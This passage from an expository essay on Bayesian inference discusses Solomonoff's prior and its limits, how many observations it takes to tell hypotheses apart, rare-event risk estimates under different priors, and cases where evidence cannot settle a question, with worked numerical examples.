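The complexity of a hypothesis depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much it can differ between languages. Suppose an interpreter *c* bits long, written in language A, can run any program written in language B. Then a hypothesis with complexity *K* in B has complexity at most *K* + *c* in A. The value of *c* depends on the two languages and is the same for every hypothesis.

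The constant adds only a fixed amount to the error bound, so it hardly matters with unlimited data, but with little data it can decide the prediction. Suppose someone has seen fifty 0s and is considering two hypotheses, "always 0" and "fifty 0s, then 1s forever". Both fit perfectly, so the odds between them are still the prior odds. In an ordinary programming language, the program for the first might be 15 bits shorter, which gives odds of about 33,000 to 1 in its favour. In a language with a one-word command for "fifty 0s, then 1s" and no easy way to repeat a symbol forever, the odds could favour the second by just as much. Forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes raise a similar difficulty, because the record so far fits both the hypothesis that one will happen and the hypothesis that none will.

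Rathmanner and Hutter accept that any string has complexity 1 in some language. They consider this a philosophical nuisance that only contrived languages cause, and suggest using "natural" languages, any two of which have short interpreters for each other. But they admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural", and that choosing the most natural language as the standard would be circular.

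The choice of language can change the prior greatly even when the interpreters are short. If two languages have 100-bit interpreters for each other, the complexity of any hypothesis can differ between them by up to 100 bits in either direction. The prior odds between two hypotheses can then differ by a factor of up to 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, which is far more than 50 bits of data could normally overcome.

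Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that how reassuring the theorem is depends on whether we choose the languages or the sequence first. If we fix two languages and then consider longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero. But someone with a particular data set already has a fixed sequence, and the difference can then be "literally anything", depending on which languages they choose.

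Sterkenburg also points out that choosing a language is equivalent to choosing the weights in a mixture of hypotheses. The guarantees come from dominance, which holds for any positive weights, so they give no special support to simplicity. This seems right, so "I used Solomonoff's prior" doesn't fully specify a prior. Someone who uses such a prior to draw a conclusion from limited data should name the language and check whether the conclusion still holds with another reasonable one.

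### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. His target was Carnap's inductive logic, but the argument applies to any method that turns past data into probabilities for the next bit. Given such a method, we can build a sequence that defeats it:

1. Calculate the method's probability that the first bit is 1. If it is above one half, make the first bit 0. Otherwise make it 1.
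2. Show the method that bit, calculate its probability that the next bit is 1, and choose the next bit by the same rule.
3. Continue forever.

The method never gives a probability above one half to the bit that actually comes next. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program that contains the method can carry out these steps.

For example, suppose each bit of a sequence is 0 when Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The rule starts with a probability of 1/2 for a 1, so the first bit is 1. Its probability for another 1 is now 2/3, so the second bit is 0. That brings the probability back to 1/2, so the third bit is 1, and the sequence continues as 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. Despite this simple pattern, Laplace's rule never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2. A better method could recognise the alternation, but the same steps would then produce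 a different sequence that the better method would fail to predict.

A mixture of all the computable hypotheses would eventually learn any sequence built this way, so no program can calculate that mixture. This is because a computer can list every possible program but can't pick out exactly those that always produce a prediction, since some run forever without giving an answer.

Putnam thought that scientists could do better by accepting the earliest proposed hypothesis that still fits the data. This method eventually settles on the true hypothesis if anyone ever proposes it. Sterkenburg replies in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that the method relies on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program could generate every computable hypothesis for it, and a Bayesian with the same outside help would do just as well. So the limitation applies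 to all computable methods, Bayesian or not.

### Where Solomonoff's prior escapes the argument and where it doesn't

Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's idea mathematically rigorous around 1970, kept the unreliable programs in the class, which allows a computer to list all of its members. Some of these programs eventually stop producing output, so their probabilities for "next bit 0" and "next bit 1" can add up to less than one.

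A computer can also approximate the prior's probability for any string from below. It runs all the programs for longer and longer and adds up the weights of those whose output begins with the string. The total never falls and approaches the right value, but nobody can tell how close it is. The prior therefore belongs to the same class as the hypotheses it dominates. Sterkenburg accepts that the prior escapes Putnam's argument in this respect, because a class that includes hypotheses whose probabilities can only be approximated this way can contain a universal member.

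But to make predictions, a learner needs the probability that the next bit is 1. This is the prior's probability for the data followed by a 1, divided by its probability for the data alone. Both numbers rise during the approximation, so their ratio can rise or fall.

Sterkenburg uses Putnam's argument to prove that no computer can approximate these predictions from below. Suppose one could. We could then keep adding 1s to a sequence until the computer confirmed that the prior gave another 1 a probability above one half, then add a 0. Repeating this forever would produce a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s that the prior had given a probability below one half. That is impossible, because the probability that the prior gives to the correct next digit approaches 1 on every computable sequence.

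A computer can still produce estimates that eventually settle on the right prediction, but with no sign of when they have done so. Sterkenburg shows that Putnam's argument also works if we count every method of this weaker kind as a possible learner, and that it works again for every further enlargement of the same type. No predictor in any of these classes, including Solomonoff's prior, can learn everything that the others in its class can.

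In practice, anyone who wants a prediction has to stop the calculation early. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable method, and it fails on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg adds that two such approximations need not converge on the same predictions, even when the data come from a computable source. He also notes that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior for some choice of language and time limit. The advice to approximate the prior therefore gives almost no guidance until someone specifies both. After that, it describes a particular prior, which we can test like any other.

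Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 study of neural networks by Mingard and colleagues. They found that networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly, and they suggested a connection with Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but the connection unhelpful, because the useful question is which kinds of data suit this bias.

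Computable Bayesians have another limitation. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot considers learners who try to predict computable sequences. If some computable learner can master a set of these sequences, so can some computable Bayesian. But in general that Bayesian can't become highly confident in their correct predictions, however much data they see, and can't use a prior that includes all their relevant background knowledge.

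### If the truth is not computable

There are only countably many programs, so almost every possible bias of a coin is uncomputable. If the true bias is uncomputable, Solomonoff's prior gives it zero weight. This does little harm, because some computable bias is always as close to the true one as we like. Over a million tosses, a bias that is correct to three decimal places predicts almost as well as the true one, and specifying it takes only ten or twenty extra bits. The total error may no longer be bounded, but it grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses.

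In other cases, Solomonoff's prior cannot learn to predict well. One example is the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a computer will eventually halt if its program comes from coin tosses. Someone who knew the digits would predict them perfectly, but neither Solomonoff's prior nor any computable method can gain more than a fixed total advantage over coin-flip guessing. The assumption that nature is computable is much weaker than the assumptions behind most statistical models, but it is still an assumption about the world, and Sterkenburg treats it as substantive and hard to evaluate.

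### Does any computable method do better?

Defenders can reply that the prior predicts well whenever any computable method does. Log loss, a standard score for predictions, is one bit for a coin-flip guess and more for a worse one. By dominance, the prior's total log loss on any sequence exceeds that of a computable method by at most the method's complexity in bits. This holds even if the process that produced the data is not computable.

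*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a program can still beat the prior on a particular sequence, as a program that always predicts 0 does on a sequence of 0s. But such a program can never lead by more than a fixed number of bits, and it falls behind without limit on the sequence that Putnam's steps build against it. So no computable method does better than the prior on every sequence.

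The reply is correct, but it compares methods people can use with one they can't. The permitted lead may also be larger than any lead that could show up in a realistic data set. Rathmanner and Hutter add that a predictor that does better than the prior in one environment must do worse in another. But they say this of Bayesian mixtures in general, so it is no reason to prefer Solomonoff's weights to any others.

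The best prediction also depends on how one measures error. In an example from *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a sequence is either all 1s, with prior probability 3/4, or all 0s. The Bayesian probability of a first 1 is 3/4, which minimizes average log loss. Under squared Hellinger error, which compares the square roots of probabilities, the best prediction is 9/10.

Anyone with a computer can get a smaller version of the defenders' guarantee. If they give equal weight to 1,000 forecasting programs that they can run, and update the weights by Bayes' rule, they can calculate every prediction, and their total log loss will never be more than about 10 bits above that of the best program in the set, whatever the data.

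## Calculating how much evidence is needed and how long it will take

The error bounds for Solomonoff's prior cover an endless series of predictions, but most people need an answer by some date. When we are choosing between two hypotheses, we can estimate how long it will take to gather enough evidence. The estimate depends on the prior odds, the odds we would be willing to act on, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence per observation.

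### The formula

Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so it adds their logarithms. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 1 in 1,000. The odds against it are 999 to 1, so its log odds are −ln 999, or about −6.9. Odds of 99 to 1 in its favour correspond to log odds of ln 99, or about 4.6. The evidence therefore has to raise the log odds by 11.5. Each observation raises them by the divergence *D* on average, which gives

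observations needed ≈ [ln(prior odds against the truth) + ln(odds wanted)] ÷ *D*

If a coin's true bias is 0.6 and the rival hypothesis is that it is fair, *D* is about 0.0201 per toss, and the learner needs about 570 tosses. The table gives the number of tosses for other biases and priors, again with a target of 99 to 1.

| True bias | *D* per toss | Prior of 1 in 10 | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in a billion |
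|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0201 | 340 | 570 | 1,260 |
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 1,360 | 2,300 | 5,060 |
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 34,000 | 57,500 | 126,600 |

Making the prior a million times smaller, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, only slightly more than doubles the number of tosses needed. With a bias of 0.6, each further tenfold reduction in the prior adds about 114 tosses. But moving the true bias from 0.6 to 0.51 multiplies the number by a hundred, because near one half the divergence is about twice the square of the distance from one half.

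People who disagree about the prior therefore don't always have to agree on one before collecting data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy represents a scientific community's priors as a range, and explains that a low prior only makes a true hypothesis take longer to overtake its rivals. If the most sceptical member gives the 0.6 hypothesis a prior of one in a billion, a typical run of 1,260 tosses brings everyone to odds of at least 99 to 1 in its favour.

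The formula can underestimate how much evidence is needed, for several reasons. One is that it compares two exact hypotheses, while people often have only a vague alternative in mind. Someone who gives a credence of 1 in 1,000 to the coin being biased, and spreads that credence evenly over all biases, puts very little of it near 0.6, so they would need a little over 700 tosses instead of 570.

The formula also assumes that the observations are independent given each hypothesis. Ten news stories about one study don't provide ten times as much evidence as the study itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends treating a group of dependent results as a single observation.

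Recording results coarsely also loses evidence. Suppose someone tosses the 0.6 coin in groups of three and writes down only which side came up more often in each group. They lose about a quarter of the evidence, so they need about 780 tosses.

Outside textbook models, people can rarely calculate *D*, but a rough likelihood ratio is often enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* discusses the example of continental drift. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and their rocks and species match. This is much more probable if the continents were once joined, though nobody could say exactly how much more. But most geologists rejected drift until the 1960s because they knew of no force that could move a continent. Geologists then found a plausible mechanism, which made the prior odds against drift less extreme, and magnetic stripes on the sea floor,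 which added new evidence.

### From averages to guarantees

After 570 tosses, the *average* log odds reach the target, but the learner has only about an even chance of being at 99 to 1 or better. The log likelihood ratio has a mean of 11.5 and a standard deviation of about 4.7, so a moderately unlucky run leaves the learner far short. The learner needs about 1,110 tosses, almost twice as many, for a 95% chance of reaching the target.

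James Hawthorne, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on inductive logic, gives two theorems that use averages to derive guarantees for a finite number of observations.

The first covers experiments that could refute the rival outright. Suppose that, if the true hypothesis holds, each of *m* experiments has a probability of at least *δ* of producing an outcome that is impossible under the rival. The chance that at least one of them does so is at least

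1 − (1 − *δ*)^*m*

With a *δ* of 10%, 19 experiments have at least an 86.5% chance of refuting the rival, and 44 have at least a 99% chance. Hawthorne's example compares a theory that protons decay very rarely with a theory that they never decay. A single decay would refute the second theory, however high its prior, so physicists can make up for a tiny *δ* by watching trillions of protons.

The second theorem covers the more common case in which no single outcome can refute the rival. Let *t* be the log likelihood ratio that the learner wants, and let *V* be the variance of the log likelihood ratio from one observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of the Probabilistic Refutation Theorem* shows that, once *nD* is greater than *t*,

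chance of falling short after *n* observations ≤ *nV* ÷ (*nD* − *t*)²

This applies Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance of a quantity and so can greatly overestimate how much evidence is needed. For the 0.6 coin, it guarantees a 95% chance of success only after about 2,980 tosses, although about 1,110 are enough.

In Hawthorne's example, the goal is a likelihood ratio of 16 between a coin bias of two-thirds and a bias of one-third. Going by the averages, this should take 12 tosses. A simplified version of the bound requires 204 tosses for a 95% chance of reaching that ratio, but only 43 are needed. So when the likelihoods are known, it is better to calculate or simulate the chance of success directly. Hawthorne also makes this point, and says the theorems are meant to assure us before we consider any particular pair of hypotheses.

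These theorems avoid Glymour and Earman's objection to the classical convergence theorems because they use probabilities under the true hypothesis instead of under the learner's prior. But they compare only two hypotheses at a time. A learner with many rivals to eliminate must use the combined prior odds of all the rivals against the truth, and the divergence of the closest rival. A flat prior on a coin's bias includes rivals arbitrarily close to the truth, so the learner must decide how close an estimate needs to be before calculating how long it will take to get there.

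### Rare events

The formula is especially discouraging for events that seldom happen. Suppose a town wants to know whether the yearly chance of a severe flood is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and its records show no such flood in 50 years. A year without a flood has a probability of 0.99 under the first hypothesis and 0.999 under the second, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower risk is

(0.999 ÷ 0.99)⁵⁰ ≈ 1.6

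Someone who started at even odds would still have a credence of 39% in the higher risk. The evidence would favor the lower risk by a factor of 20 only after about 330 years without a flood. A single flood is ten times as probable under the higher risk, so it would cancel out the evidence from about 250 years without one.

Records from other places can shorten the wait. If the lower risk is correct, 50 years of records from 20 towns typically give a factor of around 800. But the towns must have the same risk and flood independently, and nobody can pool records this way for an event that would affect the whole world.

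A prior over every possible risk, instead of just two, doesn't solve the problem. Beta priors are the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet priors described earlier, and their two parameters are the numbers of imaginary events and non-events. The table shows the estimated risk for next year under three Beta priors, which all have full support and start with an average risk of 50%.

| Both parameters | 50 years, no events | 500 years, no events | 50 years, one event |
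|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat) | 1.9% | 0.20% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 (Jeffreys's rule) | 1.0% | 0.10% | 2.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.002% | 2.0% |

After 50 years without an event, the highest estimate is almost a hundred times the lowest. An insurer covering a $100 million loss would expect to pay about $1.9 million a year under the first prior and $20,000 under the last.

More quiet years don't close this gap. When nothing has happened, the estimate is roughly the number of imaginary events divided by the number of years, so after 500 years all three estimates have fallen about tenfold, but the largest is still about a hundred times the smallest. One real event brings them within a factor of two of each other. Anyone who estimates the risk of something that has never happened should therefore report estimates under several priors, because the choice of prior can matter more than another century of quiet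 data.

### When the exact prior stops mattering

In the table, the difference between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks as quiet years accumulate, but the ratio doesn't. Pruss (2012), in *Priors don't wash out*, argues that the ratio is what matters. Two people who see the same evidence, like Ana and Tom, keep the same ratio between their odds. If Sam starts with a credence of 0.1 in some claim and Jennifer starts with 0.9, Jennifer will be at about 0.99988 when Sam reaches 0.99. Sam will still think the claim is about 80 times as likely to be false as Jennifer does.

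One commenter preferred the difference between the two credences, which does go to zero. Both measures are legitimate, and which one to use depends on the decision. Sam and Jennifer will soon make the same bet if they are betting on the claim at even odds. But if the claim is that a chemical plant is safe, and they are pricing insurance against its being unsafe, their prices will still differ by a factor of about 81.

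In 1963, Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage worked out when an analyst estimating a quantity can use a flat prior in place of their real one. They called this stable estimation. The data must strongly favour a small region, and the real prior must be nearly constant within that region and not enormously higher anywhere else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves a closely related result. If the prior density outside some region is never more than *K* times the lowest density inside it, then the posterior odds that the truth lies outside the region are at most *K* times what they would be with a flat prior.

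For example, suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the bias lies outside the range from 0.55 to 0.65 is about 0.12%. If *K* is 10, this probability is at most about 1.2%, and if *K* is 100, it is at most 11%. After 2,000 tosses with 1,200 heads, it is at most about 0.5% even if *K* is 1,000. The analyst can use these limits without knowing their prior exactly, as long as they know it isn't too lopsided.

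This also explains why the flood estimates disagreed. After 50 quiet years, all three Beta priors lead to a credence of more than 95% that the yearly risk is below 6%. But the prior with parameters of 0.01 isn't close to constant within that range. Its density rises steeply as the risk approaches zero, and the average risk depends on how it rises. The earlier learner who is almost certain that a coin is fair violates the third condition instead. Their prior has a spike at one half, so no finite *K* exists for a region that excludes the spike.

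The Bernstein-von Mises theorem gives the limiting shape of the posterior as data accumulate, which is typically a normal distribution (*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, 2026). In ordinary models with a fixed number of unknowns, this distribution is centred on an estimate that depends only on the data, and its width doesn't depend on the prior either. The prior mainly needs a density that is continuous and positive at the truth.

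For a coin, the posterior's width (its standard deviation) after *n* tosses is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true bias. For a coin with a bias of 0.6, that is 0.015 after 1,000 tosses. Suppose one analyst has a flat prior and another has a Beta prior with both parameters at 50, which is equivalent to 100 imaginary tosses split evenly between heads and tails. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, their estimates are 0.600 and 0.591, a difference of a little over half the width. After 6,000 heads in 10,000, the difference is only a fifth of the width. The prior's effect shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, while the remaining uncertainty shrinks only as 1/√*n*, so the prior eventually becomes a minor source of error.

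The theorem describes what happens in the limit as the number of observations grows, and with more unknowns, it can take more observations to become a good approximation. *Stationary Point Constrained Inference via Diffeomorphisms* (2025) uses a bound from Panov and Spokoiny on the error of the approximation, which is generally of order *p*³/*n* for *p* unknowns and *n* observations. To get the same guarantee with 20 unknowns as with two, an analyst would need a thousand times as many observations. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so the approximation may be good with far fewer. According to *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008), the usual theorem breaks down when there are infinitely many unknowns.

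### Why many unknowns slow learning

In an ordinary model with a few unknowns, the typical error is proportional to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times the data. In some problems the error shrinks faster. *A semi-parametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem at rate $n^{-3/2}$ for frequency estimation* (2026) shows that, under its conditions, the error in estimating a frequency is proportional to *n*^(−3/2), even when the shape of the signal is unknown. Halving that error takes only about 1.6 times the data.

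Learning a whole function is usually much harder. Lecture notes by Kleijn (2022) cover Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart's standard theorem on how fast posteriors converge. Roughly, the theorem requires that the prior give enough probability to hypotheses near the truth, and that the data be able to distinguish the truth from hypotheses further away. These conditions correspond to the numerator and denominator in the working formula.

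Suppose we want to learn a function of *d* inputs, and assume only that it can't change faster than some fixed rate. To know it to within an error of *ε*, we need its value at about (1/*ε*)^*d* points. Each value is a separate unknown, so the prior probability of being close to the truth at every point is roughly the product of the probabilities for each point. The log of the prior odds against being close to the truth is therefore roughly proportional to (1/*ε*)^*d*.

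Meanwhile, if the measurements have ordinary random errors, the divergence between two functions that differ by *ε* is proportional to *ε*². Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

observations needed ∝ (1/*ε*)^(*d* + 2)

The error therefore shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/(*d* + 2)). No method, Bayesian or otherwise, can guarantee a faster rate without stronger assumptions.

| What we want to learn | Error proportional to | Data needed to halve the error |
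|---|---|---|
| A few unknowns in an ordinary model | *n*^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| A function of one input | *n*^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| A function of two inputs | *n*^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |
| A function of ten inputs | *n*^(−1/12) | 4,096 times as much |

With ten inputs, someone with 1,000 observations would need about four million to halve their error. A consistent posterior would still reach the truth eventually, but it would take longer than almost anyone could wait.

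Stronger assumptions can make the problem manageable. If the function of ten inputs is smooth enough to have five well-behaved derivatives, the best possible rate improves to *n*^(−1/4), and halving the error takes 16 times the data instead of 4,096 times. An analyst who builds such an assumption into the prior learns faster if it is true, but may converge slowly or to the wrong function if it is false. With many inputs and limited data, the narrower prior is often the better choice, because an analyst using the wide one would learn almost nothing in the time available.

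### Can a guess of 10% be corrected to one in ten million?

*EAs Should Use Less Bayesian Reasoning*, a 2026 post on an effective altruism forum, argues that updating can't correct an arbitrary first guess. In its example, someone guesses that there is a 10% chance of a pandemic killing more than a billion people this century, and may be willing to revise that guess only tenfold with each new piece of information. If the real probability is one in ten million, the post argues, they would need an overwhelming amount of information to reach it.

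To go from 10% to one in ten million, the odds have to fall by a factor of about 1.1 million, which is 20 bits if each bit halves the odds. At the post's rate of a factor of ten per piece of information, six pieces would be enough. With the 0.6 coin, it would take about 690 tosses. So 20 bits isn't an overwhelming amount of evidence, but the number of observations needed to get it depends on how many bits each one carries.

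A tenfold revision takes 3.3 bits of evidence, and few news stories about pandemics provide that much. Centuries without a catastrophic pandemic are even weaker evidence, and how much they change the estimate depends on the probability distribution behind the 10%. One commenter on the post complained that people adjust single numbers when real Bayesian updating changes a whole distribution, and the distinction matters a great deal here.

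Suppose someone gives a credence of one half to a 20% risk per century and one half to no risk. They estimate a 10% risk for the next century, and it would take 65 centuries without the event to lower that estimate to one in ten million. Someone with a Beta(1, 9) prior also starts at 10%, but would need about ten million such centuries to reach the same estimate.

Another commenter defended Bayesian reasoning with a version of the folklore, saying that people who know their guess is weak should have a very wide prior, and that updating will then bring them as close as they like to the right answer. Someone replied by asking whether enough information would arrive "within the relevant time frame", which is the right question. If the only evidence is whether such a pandemic happens, then enough clearly would not arrive in this case. A century without one would lower the first person's estimate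 from 10% to 8.9%, and the second person's to 9.1%.

The post is therefore right that we should distrust a guess that only an uneventful record could correct. But this isn't a reason to prefer another method, because that method would have to rely on the same record. Research on how often dangerous viruses reach people and what stops them from spreading could provide 20 bits of evidence much sooner, as long as its findings would be more probable under one hypothesis than the other.

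## Checking that the evidence can tell the hypotheses apart

The formula for the number of observations needed divides by the divergence *D*, so it is undefined when *D* is zero. In that case, more data of the same kind never help. Plentiful data can also leave a question open because people are unsure what the data mean, or because the learner's choices prevent useful data from being collected.

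### Data that don't bear on the question

Belot's coin is the simplest case. Suppose a learner thinks the coin is equally likely to have a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. Separately, they are 50% confident that it is a nickel, 30% that it is a dime and 20% that it is a quarter.

| Tosses | Heads | Biased towards heads | Nickel | Dime | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
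| 10 | 7 | 94% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 100 | 67 | over 99.99999% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The credences about the denomination stay at the prior throughout, because the tosses can change them only if the prior links the denomination to the bias. Suppose the learner has heard that 80% of trick nickels favour heads, but only 20% of trick dimes and quarters do. Once the tosses have shown that the coin favours heads, the learner's credence that it is a nickel rises from 50% to 80% and stops there. If the learner had heard the reverse, the same tosses would lower that credence to 20%. So a posterior that differs from the prior doesn't show that the data can distinguish the hypotheses. A better check is to simulate larger and larger data sets, analyse them with two very different priors, and see whether the posteriors approach each other.

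Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that a Bayesian can always analyse a problem like this by putting a proper prior on every unknown, but for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior.

For example, someone weighs an object many times on a scale that may be off by a constant amount. They expect the object to weigh 100 grams and the scale to be accurate, with a standard deviation of 10 grams for both the weight and the scale's error. The average reading is 110. They now know that the weight plus the error is 110 grams, but how they divide the extra 10 grams between the two depends only on their prior. They estimate the weight at 105 ± 7.1 grams, and more weighings on the same scale won't narrow that range. The weighings also leave their belief about the weight *minus* the error unchanged.

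A wider prior makes this worse. With a standard deviation of 1,000 grams for each unknown, the estimate becomes 105 ± 707 grams. With an improper flat prior on both, the posterior for the weight has an infinite total, a danger Poirier also warns about. A different kind of observation would solve the problem. Weighing a standard 100-gram weight would measure the scale's error directly, just as looking at the coin would reveal its denomination.

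### Data that narrow the answer to a range

Often the data rule out some answers but can't show which of the rest is true. Econometricians call this partial identification, an idea they associate with Charles Manski.

Suppose a city surveys 10,000 households about smoke alarms. Of these, 80% reply, and 60% of those who reply have one, which is 48% of all the households surveyed. If none of the other households has an alarm, the true share is 48%, and if all of them do, it is 68%. Surveying more households with the same response rate would make the two ends of this range more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together.

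A Bayesian can still produce a single figure. A flat prior on the share of alarms among the households that didn't reply gives an estimate of 58%, while assuming that they resemble the households that did reply gives 60%. Both estimates depend on the prior to select a point within the range of 48% to 68% given by the data, so anyone who reports the point should report the range too. If the city would subsidise alarms whenever fewer than 75% of households had one, it could decide without narrowing the range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) treats choosing between scientific theories that the evidence can't separate as a decision problem of this kind.

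### When people disagree about what the evidence means

Two economists can read the same study and draw different conclusions because one of them distrusts its methods. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) ask whether enough shared evidence would lead such people to agree.

In a simple version of their model, Nora and Felix read an endless series of reports on whether a policy works. Each report is either positive or negative, and the reports' accuracy is the long-run share that are correct. If the accuracy were 75% and both readers knew this, they would both learn the answer, because the share of positive reports would approach 75% if the policy worked and 25% if it didn't.

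But suppose the share settled at 60%. Both readers would become certain that the policy worked, because 60% is closer to 75% than to 25%, and neither would ever question the assumed accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this unreasonable, so they assume that each reader gives some probability to every range of possible accuracies.

As a result, even an endless series of reports gives them only a finite amount of evidence. In the limit, only the long-run share of positive reports matters, and its likelihood ratio is finite because every share is possible whether or not the policy works.

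Suppose Nora starts with a credence of 1/3 that the policy works and Felix starts with 2/3. Nora is 99% sure that the accuracy is between 74.5% and 75.5%, and Felix is 99% sure that it is between 76.5% and 77.5%. Each gives the remaining 1% to the reports being uninformative, in which case any share of positive reports is equally likely whether or not the policy works. The table shows their final credences that the policy works.

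| Long-run share of positive reports | Nora | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99.98% | 67% |
| 77% | 33% | 99.99% |
| 60% | 33% | 67% |
| 25% | 0.005% | 67% |

Whatever the share is, at least one of them returns to their prior, and their credences differ by about a third or more. Before reading anything, each is about 99% sure that they will learn the truth and about 99% sure that the other won't.

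Reducing their doubts doesn't solve this, because the gap can remain even as the 1% and the width of the two ranges shrink towards zero and the two expected accuracies move together. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that any model in which people know exactly what the signals mean can be turned into one like this by adding an arbitrarily small uncertainty about their meaning. The result is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem because Nora and Felix do come to agree about future reports, as the theorem implies, even though they still disagree about the policy.

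They may also agree for a long time before they disagree. If 75% of the reports are positive, then after 1,000 reports both are more than 99.9% sure that the policy works, because 1,000 reports are too few to distinguish an accuracy of 75% from one of 77%. After 10,000 reports, Felix has dropped to about 86%, and after 20,000 he is back at 67%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a long period of agreement like this is typical when the uncertainty is small, so a consensus doesn't prove that people interpret the evidence the same way.

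One artificial feature of the example is that Felix expected an accuracy of 77% but considers 75% no more plausible than 5%. In a more natural version, he would consider an accuracy less plausible the further it was from what he expected, and the result would depend on how quickly the plausibility fell.

Suppose Nora and Felix both start at even odds that the policy works. Nora expects the reports to be 80% accurate, Felix expects 60%, and 80% of the reports are positive. Nora concludes that the policy works. Felix reasons that either the policy works and the reports are 80% accurate, which is 20 points from his guess, or it doesn't work and they are only 20% accurate, which is 40 points from his guess. If the density of his errors falls with the square of their size, the smaller error is four times as probable, so his credence that the policy works settles at 80% however many reports he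 reads. Making all large errors less likely by the same factor doesn't help, because the smaller error is still four times as probable as the larger one.

If Felix's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the odds are about 400 to 1 in favour of the smaller error. With a standard deviation of 5 points, they are about 26 billion to 1. So in this version of the model, disagreement disappears as the uncertainty shrinks if the distribution has thin tails, as a normal distribution does, but persists if the tails are heavy. Heavy tails are often more realistic, since uncertainty about a normal distribution's standard deviation can produce them.

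The problem is usually milder than in this example. If Nora had expected an accuracy of 75% and Felix 77%, a share of 75% would leave Felix at 99.85%, even with the same heavy tails. Heavy tails cause a large, lasting disagreement between people who start at even odds only if those people have quite different ideas of how accurate the evidence is.

Acemoglu and colleagues defend the idea that a positive report can count against the policy with the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme, but residue in every building in the country would suggest faulty instruments. They also show that people can fail to agree even when more positive reports always favour the same conclusion, although disagreement is then no longer almost certain.

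People who plan to settle a dispute with shared evidence should first write down the results they expect under each hypothesis, and what they would conclude from results neither side expected. If they disagree on either point, it is better to test the source's accuracy on questions whose answers they already know than to collect more reports.

### When the evidence depends on the learner's choices

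So far the evidence has arrived regardless of what the learner did. Now suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between a familiar option, which they know succeeds 45% of the time, and a new one, which actually succeeds 90% of the time. They start with a flat prior on the new option's success rate and always choose the option that looks better.

The flat prior has a mean of 50%, so they try the new option first. This first try has a one in ten chance of failing. If it fails, their estimate falls to 1/3 by Laplace's rule, so they return to the familiar option and never try the new one again. They still think there is about a 30% chance that the new option is better, but they no longer collect evidence about it. A later run of failures can also make them give up on the better option, which raises the total risk of doing so to about 11%.

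The flat prior has full support, so by Freedman's theorem it would lead the learner to the true rate if they kept trying the new option. The theorem doesn't guarantee that they will keep trying it.

Planning ahead reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose the learner considers how information from one trial can improve later choices, and values each payoff at 90% of the one before. Their best strategy is to try the new option again after one failure but to give up if the first two trials both fail. Two failures in a row will happen one time in a hundred, and the learner then stays with the worse option forever, even though they followed the best strategy.

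The economist Michael Rothschild showed that a seller can get stuck in the same way. His paper *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) considers a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can learn about it only by charging different prices. Even a seller who experiments optimally may never learn how demand depends on price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that the seller's problem is often equivalent to choosing between two slot machines with unknown payoffs.

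Sometimes the price that looks best to a seller provides no evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose half of customers will buy at $10 under either of two hypotheses about demand. Under the first, each $1 increase in price loses the seller 8% of all customers, and under the second it loses 3%. A seller with a credence of 40% in the first hypothesis maximises expected revenue by charging exactly $10. Sales at that price are equally probable under both hypotheses, so the seller's credence stays at 40% and the price stays at $10. The best price is about $8.13 under the first hypothesis and $13.33 under the second, so under either one the seller earns about 30 cents less per customer, on average, than at the best price.

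Even a very wide prior doesn't ensure that an agent will gather evidence that can tell its hypotheses apart. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that has a version of Solomonoff's prior over all computable environments and chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward. They construct a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow almost any fixed routine indefinitely.

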